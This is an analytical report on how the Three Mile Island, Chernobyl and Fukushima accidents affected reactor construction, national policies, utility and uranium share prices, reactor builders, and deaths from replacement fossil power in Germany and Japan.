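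The timing is strong evidence about orders, since the accident cannot have caused a collapse that came before it. It is weaker evidence about plants already under construction. The minimum construction time was about five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, but it rose sharply for those begun in 1973 and 1974, which were far enough along in 1979 for new rules to disrupt them. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident delayed some of these plants and raised their cost, but they think nobody will ever be able to determine exactly how much it contributed. The dates also cannot show whether companies would have ordered reactors again in the late 1980s, after using up their spare capacity.

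Poberejsky and Gex (2024), by contrast, argue that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but by 1979 the country was no longer on course to build nearly that many, so the accident can account for only part of the shortfall.

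Utilities cancelled boiling water reactors as well as pressurized water reactors (PWRs), the type damaged at Three Mile Island. The NRC's list of cancellations includes many PWRs and two large boiling water reactors at Montague in Massachusetts, which their owner dropped in 1980.

### Sweden's referendum

Three Mile Island had its clearest effect abroad in Sweden, where a Liberal government called a referendum with the support of the Social Democrats. In March 1980 voters chose among three options, all of which envisaged an end to nuclear power. Two of them, which together won 58 per cent, would let up to twelve reactors run for their working lives. The third, which won 39 per cent, would have closed the six existing reactors within ten years. Parliament then chose 2010 as the end date, but Sweden finished six more reactors by 1985, doubling its fleet.

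Csereklyei draws on the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that Sweden would not have held its national vote on nuclear power without the Three Mile Island accident. He found that politicians acted more from short-term party interests than from a new view of reactors. Chernobyl was a far larger accident and its fallout reached Sweden, but the government did not speed up the phase-out despite immense public pressure.

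### The reactors that resembled Chernobyl's

In most Western reactors, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. If the water boils away, the chain reaction weakens. The Soviet RBMK, the reactor type at Chernobyl, slows its neutrons with graphite. Its cooling water absorbs some of them, so when the water turns to steam, the reaction speeds up.

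The operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could power the pumps as it slowed after a shutdown. They ran the reactor at very low power, where its RBMK design is unstable, withdrew nearly all the control rods and bypassed the signals that would have shut it down. When the water boiled, power surged to an estimated 100 times the planned level. The emergency rods moved slowly, and the graphite sections at their ends initially sped up the reaction. Soviet engineers had known of this flaw since 1983 but had not fixed it. The reactor also had no proper containment.

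If similarity of design decided which reactors stop, the other fourteen RBMKs should have gone first.

| Reactors | Design | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl 1–3 | RBMK | Restarted in 1986–87, closed between 1991 and 2000 |
| Ignalina 1 and 2, Lithuania | RBMK | Unit 2 first started in 1987; closed in 2004 and 2009 |
| Eleven units in Russia | RBMK | One first started in 1990; all eleven still running in 2013 |
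| Caorso, Italy | BWR | Off for refuelling in 1986, never restarted |
| Trino, Italy | PWR | Stopped in 1987, never restarted |
| Latina, Italy | Gas-cooled, with graphite | Closed in 1987 |

The Soviet authorities treated the accident as evidence of a defect shared by RBMK reactors, but they modified the reactors rather than giving them up. Csereklyei lists more neutron absorbers, a faster shutdown system, fuel with higher enrichment and a ban on continuous running below 700 megawatts of thermal power. She adds that safety still depended largely on staff acting promptly and correctly. RBMKs produced about half of the Soviet Union's nuclear electricity, and no voter or court could challenge the decision to keep them.

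In November 1987, Italians voted on whether to repeal the state's power to overrule local councils on sites, payments to towns that hosted plants, and the national electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72 and 81 per cent voted for each repeal. None of the three questions was about closing a plant, but the government treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power itself and gave up the existing plants as well as new ones. Csereklyei counts four closures, but one of the four plants, Garigliano, had not run since 1978. Another, Latina, contained graphite like Chernobyl's reactors, but it was cooled by carbon dioxide, so it had no water in the core to boil away.

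Nuclear power supplied less than 5 per cent of Italy's electricity, and all the Italian plants except Caorso were old or small. These facts explain why Italy could give up nuclear power easily, but they have nothing to do with what went wrong at Chernobyl. The Italian closures are a clear case of contagion between reactors of different designs.

Design did matter in some other places. The United States had one large reactor that, like the RBMK, combined graphite with water cooling, the N Reactor at Hanford in Washington state. It made plutonium for weapons and sold its steam to generate electricity. The government stopped it in January 1987 for safety improvements and never restarted it, partly because the plutonium was no longer needed. The governments that singled out RBMKs did not depend on them. Western governments pressed Ukraine to close Chernobyl, and the European Union made the closure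 of the RBMKs at Ignalina a condition of Lithuania's entry.

In a May 1986 poll, after Chernobyl, 78 per cent opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States, although supporters argued that such an accident could not happen in an American plant. The evacuation rule adopted after Three Mile Island let state governments act on such doubts, because the NRC had written it assuming that they would help with the plans. Massachusetts refused to cooperate over Seabrook, a PWR just across the border in New Hampshire. The NRC's history attributes this largely to the effect of Chernobyl on the governor, Michael Dukakis. New York had also refused to cooperate over Shoreham, a finished BWR on Long Island.

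In 1988 the NRC ruled that, when judging a company's own emergency plan, it could assume officials would help in a real emergency. Seabrook got its licence, but the owner of Shoreham settled with the state and never ran the plant commercially.

### Csereklyei's study

Zsuzsanna Csereklyei, an economist in Vienna, tried to measure such effects in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She estimated how much the reactor capacity that each country began building in a given year depended on the previous year's construction starts and energy consumption, fixed differences between countries, and three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and the partial meltdown in 1969 at Lucens, a small Swiss reactor.

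An accident might affect one country for two years and another for twenty. She therefore ran 30,504 regressions per country to test every possible duration for each accident, and kept the combination that fitted best. She then put the chosen periods into a single model for all countries. The table gives the effect on the logarithm of construction starts and the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the accident had no effect.

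| Accident | Basic model | With a worldwide time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Lucens, 1969 | +0.34 (0.06) | −0.04 (0.82) |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | −0.02 (0.92) | −0.15 (0.39) |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | −0.82 (below 0.01) | −0.54 (below 0.01) |

By these estimates, Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect and Chernobyl had a large one. Three Mile Island did have a strong negative effect in the United States, which lasted to the end of the data. The effect of Chernobyl also lasted to the end of the data in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, but it ended in China in 1995, India in 1999 and South Korea in 2005. The distance of a country's capital from Chernobyl did not predict how long the effect lasted.

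Csereklyei reads the estimate of −0.82 as meaning that starts would have been 82 per cent higher without Chernobyl. In a logarithmic model, it means they would have been about 2.3 times as high (e to the power 0.82). Neither figure is reliable, because at least half of the observations are years in which a country started no reactors, and she added one megawatt to every year so that the logarithm would exist. Going from no reactor to one of 1,000 megawatts then counts as a thousandfold increase, so the estimate mostly reflects whether countries began any reactor at all.

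Choosing the best-fitting period for each country and then testing it on the same data also makes effects look stronger than they are. The estimates even have Lucens influencing Chinese and Russian building for 35 years, a kind of result Csereklyei herself calls "highly questionable".

Csereklyei's American result does not isolate the effect of Three Mile Island, because her variable marks every year from 1979 to 2009 and would also pick up the effects of excess power plants or the 1978 law. She found no significant effect from interest rates or inflation, which counts somewhat against one of Koomey and Hultman's explanations, but she had no measure of spare capacity. She notes that French construction may have declined after Chernobyl more because France already had enough capacity than because of the accident. She also cites a study by Matthew Fuhrmann that used a different model of why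 countries build nuclear plants and found a significant effect for both accidents. Csereklyei's own model does not include reactor type, so it cannot show whether countries with similar reactors reacted more strongly.

### Hostages of each other

Before each accident, engineers had seen the same fault at other plants, but nobody had acted on the warning. The Kemeny Commission told American nuclear companies to set and enforce their own standards, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO also analyses malfunctions and sends the lessons to every operator.

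The political scientist Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title was the industry's own phrase. After Three Mile Island, managers believed that a second accident anywhere in the country could put them all out of business, however well they ran their own plants. Investors had marked down other companies' shares after the accident, and federal law already required every reactor owner to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeded the plant's own insurance. Each company therefore had a direct interest in how well the others ran their plants.

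INPO cannot close a plant. It relies on embarrassment, since its president tells the assembled chief executives which plants are doing badly, on money, since the companies' mutual insurer considers its grades, and on the NRC's backing. Rees's main example is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut in March 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little result. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the company a letter blaming its top management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The order of events suggests that peer pressure worked best after the regulator had acted.

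American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90 per cent in the 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Stricter rules and competition also encouraged better performance, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The system failed to catch an acid leak at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that the acid had eaten a hole through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's lid.

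After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators copied the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Companies from both sides of the Cold War joined and began to visit each other's plants. But unlike INPO's members, WANO's had no common regulator or insurer to back it, and it kept its reviews confidential.

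TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In 2002 it admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, including records of cracks in core shrouds, and by April 2003 it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. WANO's peer reviews had not exposed the falsification. They also did not lead to a higher sea wall, because the reviewers mainly judged how well a company ran its plant and accepted the designers' assumptions about earthquakes and waves. In October 2011 WANO's members agreed to review each plant every four years instead of every six, and to cover severe accidents and some aspects of design.

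Kansai Electric ran eleven reactors, all PWRs, and by February 2012 it had lost the use of all of them because of TEPCO's accident. It was as vulnerable to another company's accident as any American company, but it had no comparable way to make TEPCO protect the generators at Fukushima from a flood.

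## What did the accident do to reactor builders, utilities and uranium suppliers?

TEPCO's shares collapsed after the accident, but investors also sold shares in companies with no connection to Fukushima Daiichi, such as German utilities and small firms exploring for uranium in Australia. Over the next seven years Siemens left the nuclear business, Areva broke up and Westinghouse went bankrupt. The share prices are fairly good evidence of financial contagion because they moved within days. The reactor builders' troubles are weaker evidence because Areva and Westinghouse also had many problems unrelated to the accident.

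### Measuring a fall in share prices

A share can fall after an accident simply because the whole market is falling. An event study tries to remove that effect. Researchers first use older data to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, in the simplest version with this formula:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

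If a share has an α of zero and a β of 0.8, and the market falls by 2 per cent in a day, the share's expected return is −1.6 per cent. If the share actually falls by 6.6 per cent, its abnormal return is −5.0 per cent.

E.ON had a gap of that size on Monday 14 March 2011, the first trading day after the weekend of the first explosion. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy*, calculated these figures for its first week:

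| Day | Gap, per cent | Running total, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Tuesday | −0.4 | −5.4 |
| Wednesday | +1.5 | −3.9 |
| Thursday | −0.8 | −4.7 |
| Friday | −1.5 | −6.2 |

The estimated loss depends on the day the count ends. E.ON had lost 3.9 per cent by Wednesday and 6.2 per cent by Friday. The method also assumes that nothing else important happened to the company in those days and that β stayed the same.

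### Shares after Fukushima

Ferstl and colleagues used a formula that also accounts for differences in returns between small and large companies, and between companies with low and high share prices relative to book value. They estimated it on three years of prices and applied it to listed companies with at least 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity: one in France, two in Germany, nine in Japan and 17 in the United States. They compared these with 17 renewable energy companies.

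*How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011) used the simple formula and followed utilities for 20 trading days. Its sample included companies that burned coal and gas, and it added three countries near Germany. The table gives cumulative abnormal returns in per cent.

| Country | Nuclear utilities, one week (Ferstl and colleagues) | Renewable energy, one week (Ferstl and colleagues) | Nuclear and conventional utilities, 20 days (Betzer and colleagues) |
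|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −9.9 | +3.2 | – |
| Germany | −6.4 | +39.6 | −3.5 |
| France | −6.3 | +13.4 | −5.6 |
| United States | −3.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Switzerland | – | – | −16.0 |
| Austria | – | – | +15.7 |
| Italy | – | – | −0.9 |

The American and Italian changes are too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and so is the Japanese gain in renewable energy. TEPCO accounts for most of the Japanese fall. Without it, the average fall in the first week was 3.0 per cent, although the other utilities lost another 8.9 per cent over the following four weeks. On 13 April, shares in every Japanese nuclear utility except TEPCO fell on reports that these companies might have to help pay TEPCO's compensation bill.

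The large share-price gains in German renewable energy come from only eight small, volatile companies. Systaic, a solar firm, beat its expected return by 96 percentage points on 15 March but was in insolvency proceedings by the start of April.

### The accident or the moratorium?

Betzer and colleagues attribute the German losses to Merkel's moratorium. On Friday 11 March, the day of the earthquake, shares in RWE, E.ON and EnBW did slightly better than expected. On Monday, when the government announced its change of course, they did 3.3 per cent worse than expected, and the companies lost €4.4 billion in market value. *How policy changes affect shareholder wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2013), the journal version of the study, concludes that the policy reaction, not the disaster, affected the value of energy companies.

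The timing does not support such a firm conclusion. On Friday nobody outside the plant knew that fuel was melting. By the time the Frankfurt exchange opened on Monday, two reactor buildings had exploded. The government made its announcement at 4:05 p.m., less than an hour and a half before the main market closed, so most of Monday's trading took place before the announcement that is supposed to explain it. Investors may have guessed what Merkel would do, or been frightened by the explosions, and daily prices are not enough to separate the two effects.

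The differences between countries are better evidence for the policy explanation. Switzerland suspended its plans for new reactors on the same Monday, and its utilities lost heavily. Austria has no nuclear plants and sells electricity in the same region, so its companies could gain from higher German prices. The United States did not change its policy, and American shares hardly moved.

France fits the pattern less well, because French utilities lost 5.6 per cent in 20 trading days even though the government defended nuclear power. Betzer and colleagues attributed this to uncertainty about French policy. But Ferstl and colleagues found that EDF fell by 3.1 and 2.7 per cent more than expected on 5 and 6 April, most likely because the government had announced plans to keep electricity prices low. Both days fall within the 20-day period, so the French loss may have had little to do with the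 accident.

Betzer and colleagues also describe a transfer of wealth from nuclear to renewable energy in Germany, since utilities lost €2.1 billion in market value over the 20 days and renewable energy companies gained €1.9 billion. These figures are not adjusted for general share price movements, which an event study is meant to remove. The two amounts may be close only by coincidence.

### Reactor type, country and nuclear share

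*The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices* (2012) compared Japanese utilities that the accident had not damaged. Shares in those with nuclear plants fell more than shares in those without, but investors did not seem to care whether a company used the same type of reactor as Fukushima Daiichi. The undamaged utilities' shares also became riskier, which suggests that investors expected lasting changes in regulation as well as a one-time loss.

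Investors were right at first to ignore reactor type, since the halt in Japan covered every type. But they missed a longer-run difference, because far more pressurized water reactors than boiling water reactors have restarted. The test is also weak, because Japan has so few nuclear utilities that a moderate difference between them would be hard to detect.

Lopatta and Kaspereit (2014), in *The cross-section of returns, benchmark model parameters, and idiosyncratic volatility*, found in an international sample that the more a firm relied on nuclear power, the more its shares fell after the accident. Firms in countries whose governments intervened more also did worse, but this mattered less than reliance on nuclear power. Owning renewable plants did not prevent a fall, although it limited the rise in β, the sensitivity of a firm's shares to market movements.

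*Environmental Disclosure and the Cost of Capital*, a study of Japanese firms, found that after the accident the return investors demanded rose less for companies with precise environmental reports. The study attributed the rise mainly to fears of an energy shortage, and less to fears of new regulation.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Economists had used the same method after the earlier accidents, mostly on American utilities. In *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983), Bowen, Castanias and Daley found abnormal falls in share prices, with larger losses for companies with large nuclear commitments, and a lasting rise in risk. According to the review by Ferstl and colleagues, another study that year found significant losses only for nuclear utilities, and a third found that investors demanded higher returns on the bonds of all electric utilities, particularly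 nuclear ones. Higher borrowing costs matter for reactors under construction because their owners borrow heavily before they can sell any electricity.

Economists disagreed about some of this, including whether the accident had changed the shares' risk. If an accident makes a share riskier, the old β gives the wrong expected return, and the error grows with each day added to the sum. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) compared the usual method with one that allows for changes in risk. Their later article, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, reports no abnormal returns after this adjustment. An early draft by Linke and Zumwalt (1980), *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital*, had found that β was about the same before and after the accident.

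After Chernobyl, the shares of American utilities fell over 20 trading days, and those of companies with reactors again fell further. No American company ran a Chernobyl-type reactor, so a shared design cannot explain the falls. In *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*, Aktar (2005) found larger losses among companies that depended more on nuclear power or were already in trouble with the regulator. After Three Mile Island, companies with plants near large cities also lost more.

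American investors reacted more clearly to the accident at Chernobyl, which involved a reactor unlike any in American plants, than to Fukushima, whose containment design many American plants shared. They may have learned from Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 that American regulators would let plants run. Ferstl and colleagues interpret the weak reaction to Fukushima as a sign that the market did not expect U.S. policy to change.

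### When rivals lose and when they gain

An accident at one company can help or hurt its rivals. They gain if its customers switch to them, which economists call the competitive effect. But if people conclude that the whole industry is more dangerous than they had thought, every company in it loses. Economists call this the contagion effect.

Suppose four companies each have a quarter of a market and one of them loses all its customers after an accident. If total demand stays the same, the other three each sell a third more. If demand falls by a quarter, their sales don't change, and if it falls further, they sell less. Rivals as a group therefore gain only if the market shrinks by less than the failed company's share.

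The market tends to shrink more after an accident when customers cannot tell which firms have the fault. Instead of avoiding only those firms, they judge every firm by the average, which the accident has just lowered. Regulators can face the same problem, though they can inspect plants and customers usually cannot. Careful firms therefore have a reason to publish evidence about themselves or to police one another, as American reactor owners did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

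Nuclear power is prone to contagion because reactor owners rarely compete for a failed owner's customers. A utility in Bavaria could not sell electricity to TEPCO's customers in Tokyo, so it stood to lose a good deal from the accident without gaining anything. Companies outside the nuclear industry, such as Austrian generators and solar firms, benefited instead.

Some reactor builders hoped to gain an advantage over their competitors. Areva and Westinghouse sold newer designs with better protection against a loss of power, and China's stricter 2012 standards favoured such designs. But the two companies won few orders afterwards, partly because Chinese companies developed their own modern design.

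### Siemens and Areva

Siemens had built Germany's reactors, and in September 2011 its chief executive, Peter Löscher, announced that it would leave nuclear power. It would still make parts such as steam turbines, which can also be used in other power stations. Löscher said the decision was a response to the clear position that German society and politics had taken on nuclear power.

Siemens is the best example of contagion among the reactor builders, but it had begun to withdraw before the accident. In 2009 it decided to leave its joint reactor company with Areva, in which it held 34 per cent. The accident ended its plan to work instead with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company.

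Areva, the French state-controlled company that sold both reactors and fuel, had a worse problem in Finland. In 2003 it and Siemens had agreed to build Olkiluoto 3, the first reactor of its new EPR design, at a fixed price of about €3 billion. The reactor was due in 2009, but regular production did not begin until 2023. By the end of 2010 Areva had already set aside more than €2 billion for losses on it. EDF's EPR at Flamanville in Normandy, due in 2012, joined the grid in December 2024 at about four times its original budget. EDF had announced the first long delay there in July 2010, eight months before the tsunami.

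Areva lost about €2.4 billion in 2011, largely because it wrote down the value of UraMin, an African mining company it had bought in 2007, when uranium prices were near their peak. The deposits had turned out poorer than expected, and the lower uranium price after Fukushima reduced their value further. The accident also reduced Areva's sales of fuel and services to Japan and Germany. In 2014 it lost almost €5 billion. The French state then put in about €4.5 billion, EDF took over the reactor business at the end of 2017, and the fuel business became a separate company, Orano.

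Without Fukushima, Areva would have had more income to cover its losses, and perhaps some new orders. It would still have lost about as much at Olkiluoto, because the contract price was fixed and the delays came from an unfinished design, inexperienced suppliers and disputes with the customer.

### Toshiba and Westinghouse

In 2006 Toshiba, which had supplied two of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, bought control of the American builder Westinghouse in a deal worth $5.4 billion. It expected dozens of reactor orders. In 2008 Westinghouse and its partners won contracts for four AP1000 reactors, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina.

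Construction began before engineers had finished the detailed design, and factories delivered large prefabricated sections late or with faults. The American regulator also made Westinghouse strengthen the building around the reactor, under a 2009 rule on aircraft crashes that was unrelated to Fukushima. At the end of 2015 Westinghouse bought its construction partner to settle a dispute over who should pay, and so took on most of the cost overruns. It filed for bankruptcy on 29 March 2017.

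The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned construction in July 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Toshiba, already weakened by an accounting scandal, sold Westinghouse in 2018.

Fukushima removed business that might have helped Toshiba pay for these overruns, though it did not cause them. Toshiba lost the prospect of new reactors in Japan. It was also due to supply two boiling water reactors to a Texas project led by NRG Energy, in which TEPCO had agreed to invest. NRG wrote off its investment in April 2011, five weeks after the earthquake. The link to the accident is direct, although cheap gas had already made the project doubtful. American gas cost less than half as much in 2011 as in 2008, and most of the other reactors that American companies had proposed never reached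 construction.

### Uranium

A reactor accident hurts uranium mining companies mainly by reducing demand for uranium. Aliyev, Devinney and colleagues (2023), in *Political discretion and risk*, studied 322 uranium companies listed in Australia and Canada, most of which were still exploring and had no mine. Their shares fell 12.2 per cent more than expected in two days and 13.7 per cent more than expected over 25 trading days.

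Investors did distinguish between these companies. A firm that worked only on uranium lost about 15 percentage points more than one with almost no uranium projects. Losses were also deepest for firms with projects in countries with moderate checks on the government. Aliyev and colleagues estimate that these firms lost about 13 points more than firms in countries with no checks, and about 5 points more than firms in countries with the strongest checks. They reason that strong checks make it hard to change mining policy, and a government without checks can make a deal with a company and keep it, but moderate checks give a company neither protection.

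The spot price of uranium, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, was close to $70 a pound just before the accident. It fell to around $50 within days, recovered a little, and then slid to less than $20 in late 2016. Fukushima clearly caused the first drop, but the long slide was also due to Kazakhstan, which had more than quadrupled its output between 2005 and 2011 and kept raising it until 2016. Japan had used only about an eighth of the world's uranium, and its utilities kept receiving some deliveries under old contracts. In 2017 TEPCO tried to cancel its contract with the Canadian producer Cameco, and an arbitration panel awarded Cameco about $40 million.

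The uranium price recovered after producers cut back. Cameco closed its largest mine in 2018, and Kazakhstan reduced its output. From 2021 an investment fund bought and stored large amounts of uranium, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western utilities looked for other suppliers. The price passed $100 in January 2024, fell to about $65 in early 2025 and stood at around $80 at the start of 2026. That was higher than just before the accident, but still lower after adjusting for inflation.

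## Were the shutdowns an overreaction or a justified response?

Governments made four different decisions after Fukushima, but people who argue about "the shutdowns" often defend or attack them all together. A reason that justifies stopping a reactor for three months may not justify closing it permanently.

| Decision | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause to check | Germany's three-month moratorium | The reactors may share a dangerous weakness, and running them during the check adds a risk worth avoiding |
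| Long halt until new standards are met | Japan from 2012 | The weakness is serious enough that plants should not run while owners fix it |
| Permanent closure of the oldest plants | Eight German reactors in 2011 | Upgrades cannot make these plants safe enough at a reasonable cost |
| Full phase-out | Germany by April 2023 | Even a plant that meets the new standards is too dangerous, given what would replace it |

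### The argument for stopping first

The argument starts from what went wrong at Fukushima Daiichi. Its designers had underestimated the tsunami, the station lost power for far longer than anyone had planned for, several units failed together, and the regulator was too close to the operators to demand better. None of these problems depends on the type of reactor, so the lessons of the accident apply to other types too.

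Other plants might have had the same weaknesses as Fukushima Daiichi, and in March 2011 nobody knew which ones did. The European stress tests and the American flood studies later found such weaknesses at many plants.

The argument also assumes that waiting does little harm compared with an accident. A reactor that stops for three months can start again with the same fuel, while a contaminated town may take decades to recover. The Japan Center for Economic Research estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost 35 to 80 trillion yen (about $330 billion to $750 billion) over forty years.

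The argument for the shutdowns was stronger in Japan than elsewhere. Governments usually answer public doubts by pointing to the regulator's checks, but Japan's regulator had failed too.

### Could the reviews run while the reactors did?

Most of the world's reactors will never face a 14-metre wave, so the argument for shutdowns is limited to plants whose hazards someone has reason to doubt. Flood estimates at other sites could still be wrong, as the Blayais flood of 1999 had made clear. The plants in doubt would include Hamaoka on the Pacific coast but not every reactor in Germany.

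A harder objection to answer is that engineers can review a plant while it runs. The United States, France and Britain did this and found real problems. A pause removes the risk only for as long as it lasts. The American regulator's benchmark is one core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, stopping seven reactors for three months avoids a chance of about 1 in 5,700 that one of them melts down.

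Supporters of a halt can reply that it gives owners a reason to make safety improvements quickly. An owner whose reactor is off loses money every day, while one whose reactor is running loses nothing if the improvements take ten years, and may lobby against them. Japanese owners installed filtered vents because they could not restart without them. American owners, whose reactors kept running, never had to install them. This seems the best argument for a long halt, although a regulator with firm deadlines can apply much of the same pressure. The French regulator did so, though it postponed some of its deadlines.

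Both sides agree that a halt does some harm, but they disagree about how much. Economists have tried to measure the harm in Germany and Japan.

### Germany's replacement power

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how other power plants would have run if the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had stayed open. They trained a machine learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices and weather. They then subtracted the closed reactors' likely output from demand and used the model to predict which plants would have run less.

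The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours (53 billion kilowatt-hours) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports about 10 and gas about 8. Lignite, a soft and dirty coal, supplied most of the rest. The economists multiplied each plant's extra emissions by published figures for the health damage such emissions cause in that part of Europe, and estimated more than 1,100 additional deaths a year.

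| Effect of the phase-out | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total, before rounding | 12.2 |

The total depends mostly on the number of deaths, which is uncertain. The economists' method does not produce standard errors, but they checked the result using readings from air pollution monitors near the plants. That gave $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at the same value of $7.9 million per life, instead of $8.7 billion. They prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants and people who live further away. Even the higher figure omits deaths caused by power stations abroad, which had to generate more as Germany exported less.

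Another study supports a lower death toll. Kharecha and Sato, in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, estimate that German coal power causes 14 deaths per terawatt-hour, with a range of 7 to 18. At that rate, the extra 35 terawatt-hours from hard coal and lignite would cause about 480 deaths a year. The total cost also depends on the value placed on a life, and falls from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion a year with the OECD's figure of about $3 million.

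*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis et al., 2022), the journal version of the study, uses data up to 2019 and gives a more cautious cost estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

### What would have happened otherwise?

All these figures compare the phase-out with a hypothetical Germany that kept its reactors, and they depend heavily on that choice of alternative. The 2020 study assumes that all ten reactors would have run until at least 2017, at 80 per cent of capacity on average. That was possible only under the law of December 2010. Compared with the 2002 phase-out law, the accident brought the closures forward only a little, so most of the cost results from that earlier decision.

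Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, which made up about a quarter of the capacity that closed in 2011, were also already idle. If they had stayed off, the whole group could not have averaged 80 per cent of its capacity, even with the other six running without a break. The estimate of lost output may therefore be too high.

Defenders of the phase-out argue that it sped up the growth of wind and solar power. The economists tested this by assuming that without the phase-out Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours a year less renewable electricity by 2017. This lowered the estimated cost of the phase-out only to $10.4 billion, partly because this extra output grew slowly over the period. Deschenes (2022) reports in *Out of phase* that the result also held in later data. Carbon dioxide is a weaker part of the calculation because German power stations are under a European emissions cap, so extra permits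 used in Germany leave fewer for others.

Kharecha and Sato considered a more demanding scenario in which Japan and Germany cut coal by as much as they actually cut nuclear power. They conclude that this would have prevented 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017. Those deaths came from coal plants that were already running before the accident, so the figure measures a missed opportunity rather than the effect of the shutdowns. It also assumes that both countries could have closed coal plants as quickly as they stopped reactors. But the scenario does answer the point about renewables, because a new wind farm can replace a coal plant as easily as a reactor.

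Estimates of deaths in Germany alone vary for the same reason. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, estimates about 5,800 avoidable deaths. In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), the campaign group WePlanet, which supports nuclear power, assumes that coal replaced the nuclear power and estimates 24,000 deaths by March 2026. Both estimates attribute deaths to closing reactors while coal plants kept running, but they range from hundreds to well over a thousand a year.

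### Electricity bills and cold weather in Japan

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, examined whether the shutdowns caused deaths by making electricity more expensive. When Japan's reactors stopped, power companies bought more fossil fuel and raised their prices, by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region between January 2011 and December 2014. People who cut back on heating to save money are more likely to die in cold weather, mainly of heart disease and strokes.

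The researchers used monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Prices rose at different times and by different amounts because regions had depended on nuclear power to different degrees, so the researchers could separate the effect of prices from national trends. They found that a 10 per cent price rise cut household electricity use by about 3 per cent two months later, and that each hour below freezing killed more people when electricity was expensive. They estimated that the higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. Extrapolating to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths.

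The scaling assumes that small towns and villages have the same weather as big cities, and that people there respond to prices and cold in the same way. Sapporo has about 2,000 hours below freezing a year and Tokyo about 43, so the result could depend heavily on the north, where many households heat with kerosene or gas. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the northern regions.

A more serious problem is that the count includes deaths from the whole price rise, not only the part caused by the shutdown. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel in these years. Okinawa had no nuclear power, yet its electricity prices rose by 14 per cent, between a third and a half of the rise in the Tokyo, Kansai and Hokkaido regions. Okinawa relied on coal and oil, so fuel prices probably affected it more than other places. Even so, many of the 1,280 deaths might have occurred with the reactors running.

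Burning more fossil fuel also polluted Japan's air, an effect the study of prices leaves out. According to Kharecha and Sato, coal plants generated 155 terawatt-hours more between 2011 and 2017 than they would have at the 2010 level, and gas plants generated 633 more. At their rates of 12 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.77 for gas, that comes to about 2,300 deaths in seven years, with a range of roughly 1,200 to 3,000. Japan's replacement power killed fewer people per unit than Germany's because most of it came from gas.

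### Harm from the accident and the evacuation

Neidell and colleagues compare their estimate of deaths from the price rise with the deaths from the accident. They cite a projection that radiation will eventually cause 130 deaths, and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths due to the evacuation by March 2015. Most of the evacuation deaths were among old and sick people who had to leave hospitals, care homes and familiar surroundings. The two figures total about 1,360, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths estimated for the 21 cities. The claim that the price rise killed more people than the accident therefore depends on the national estimate. An early abstract, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), stated this claim outright, but the revised abstract omits it.

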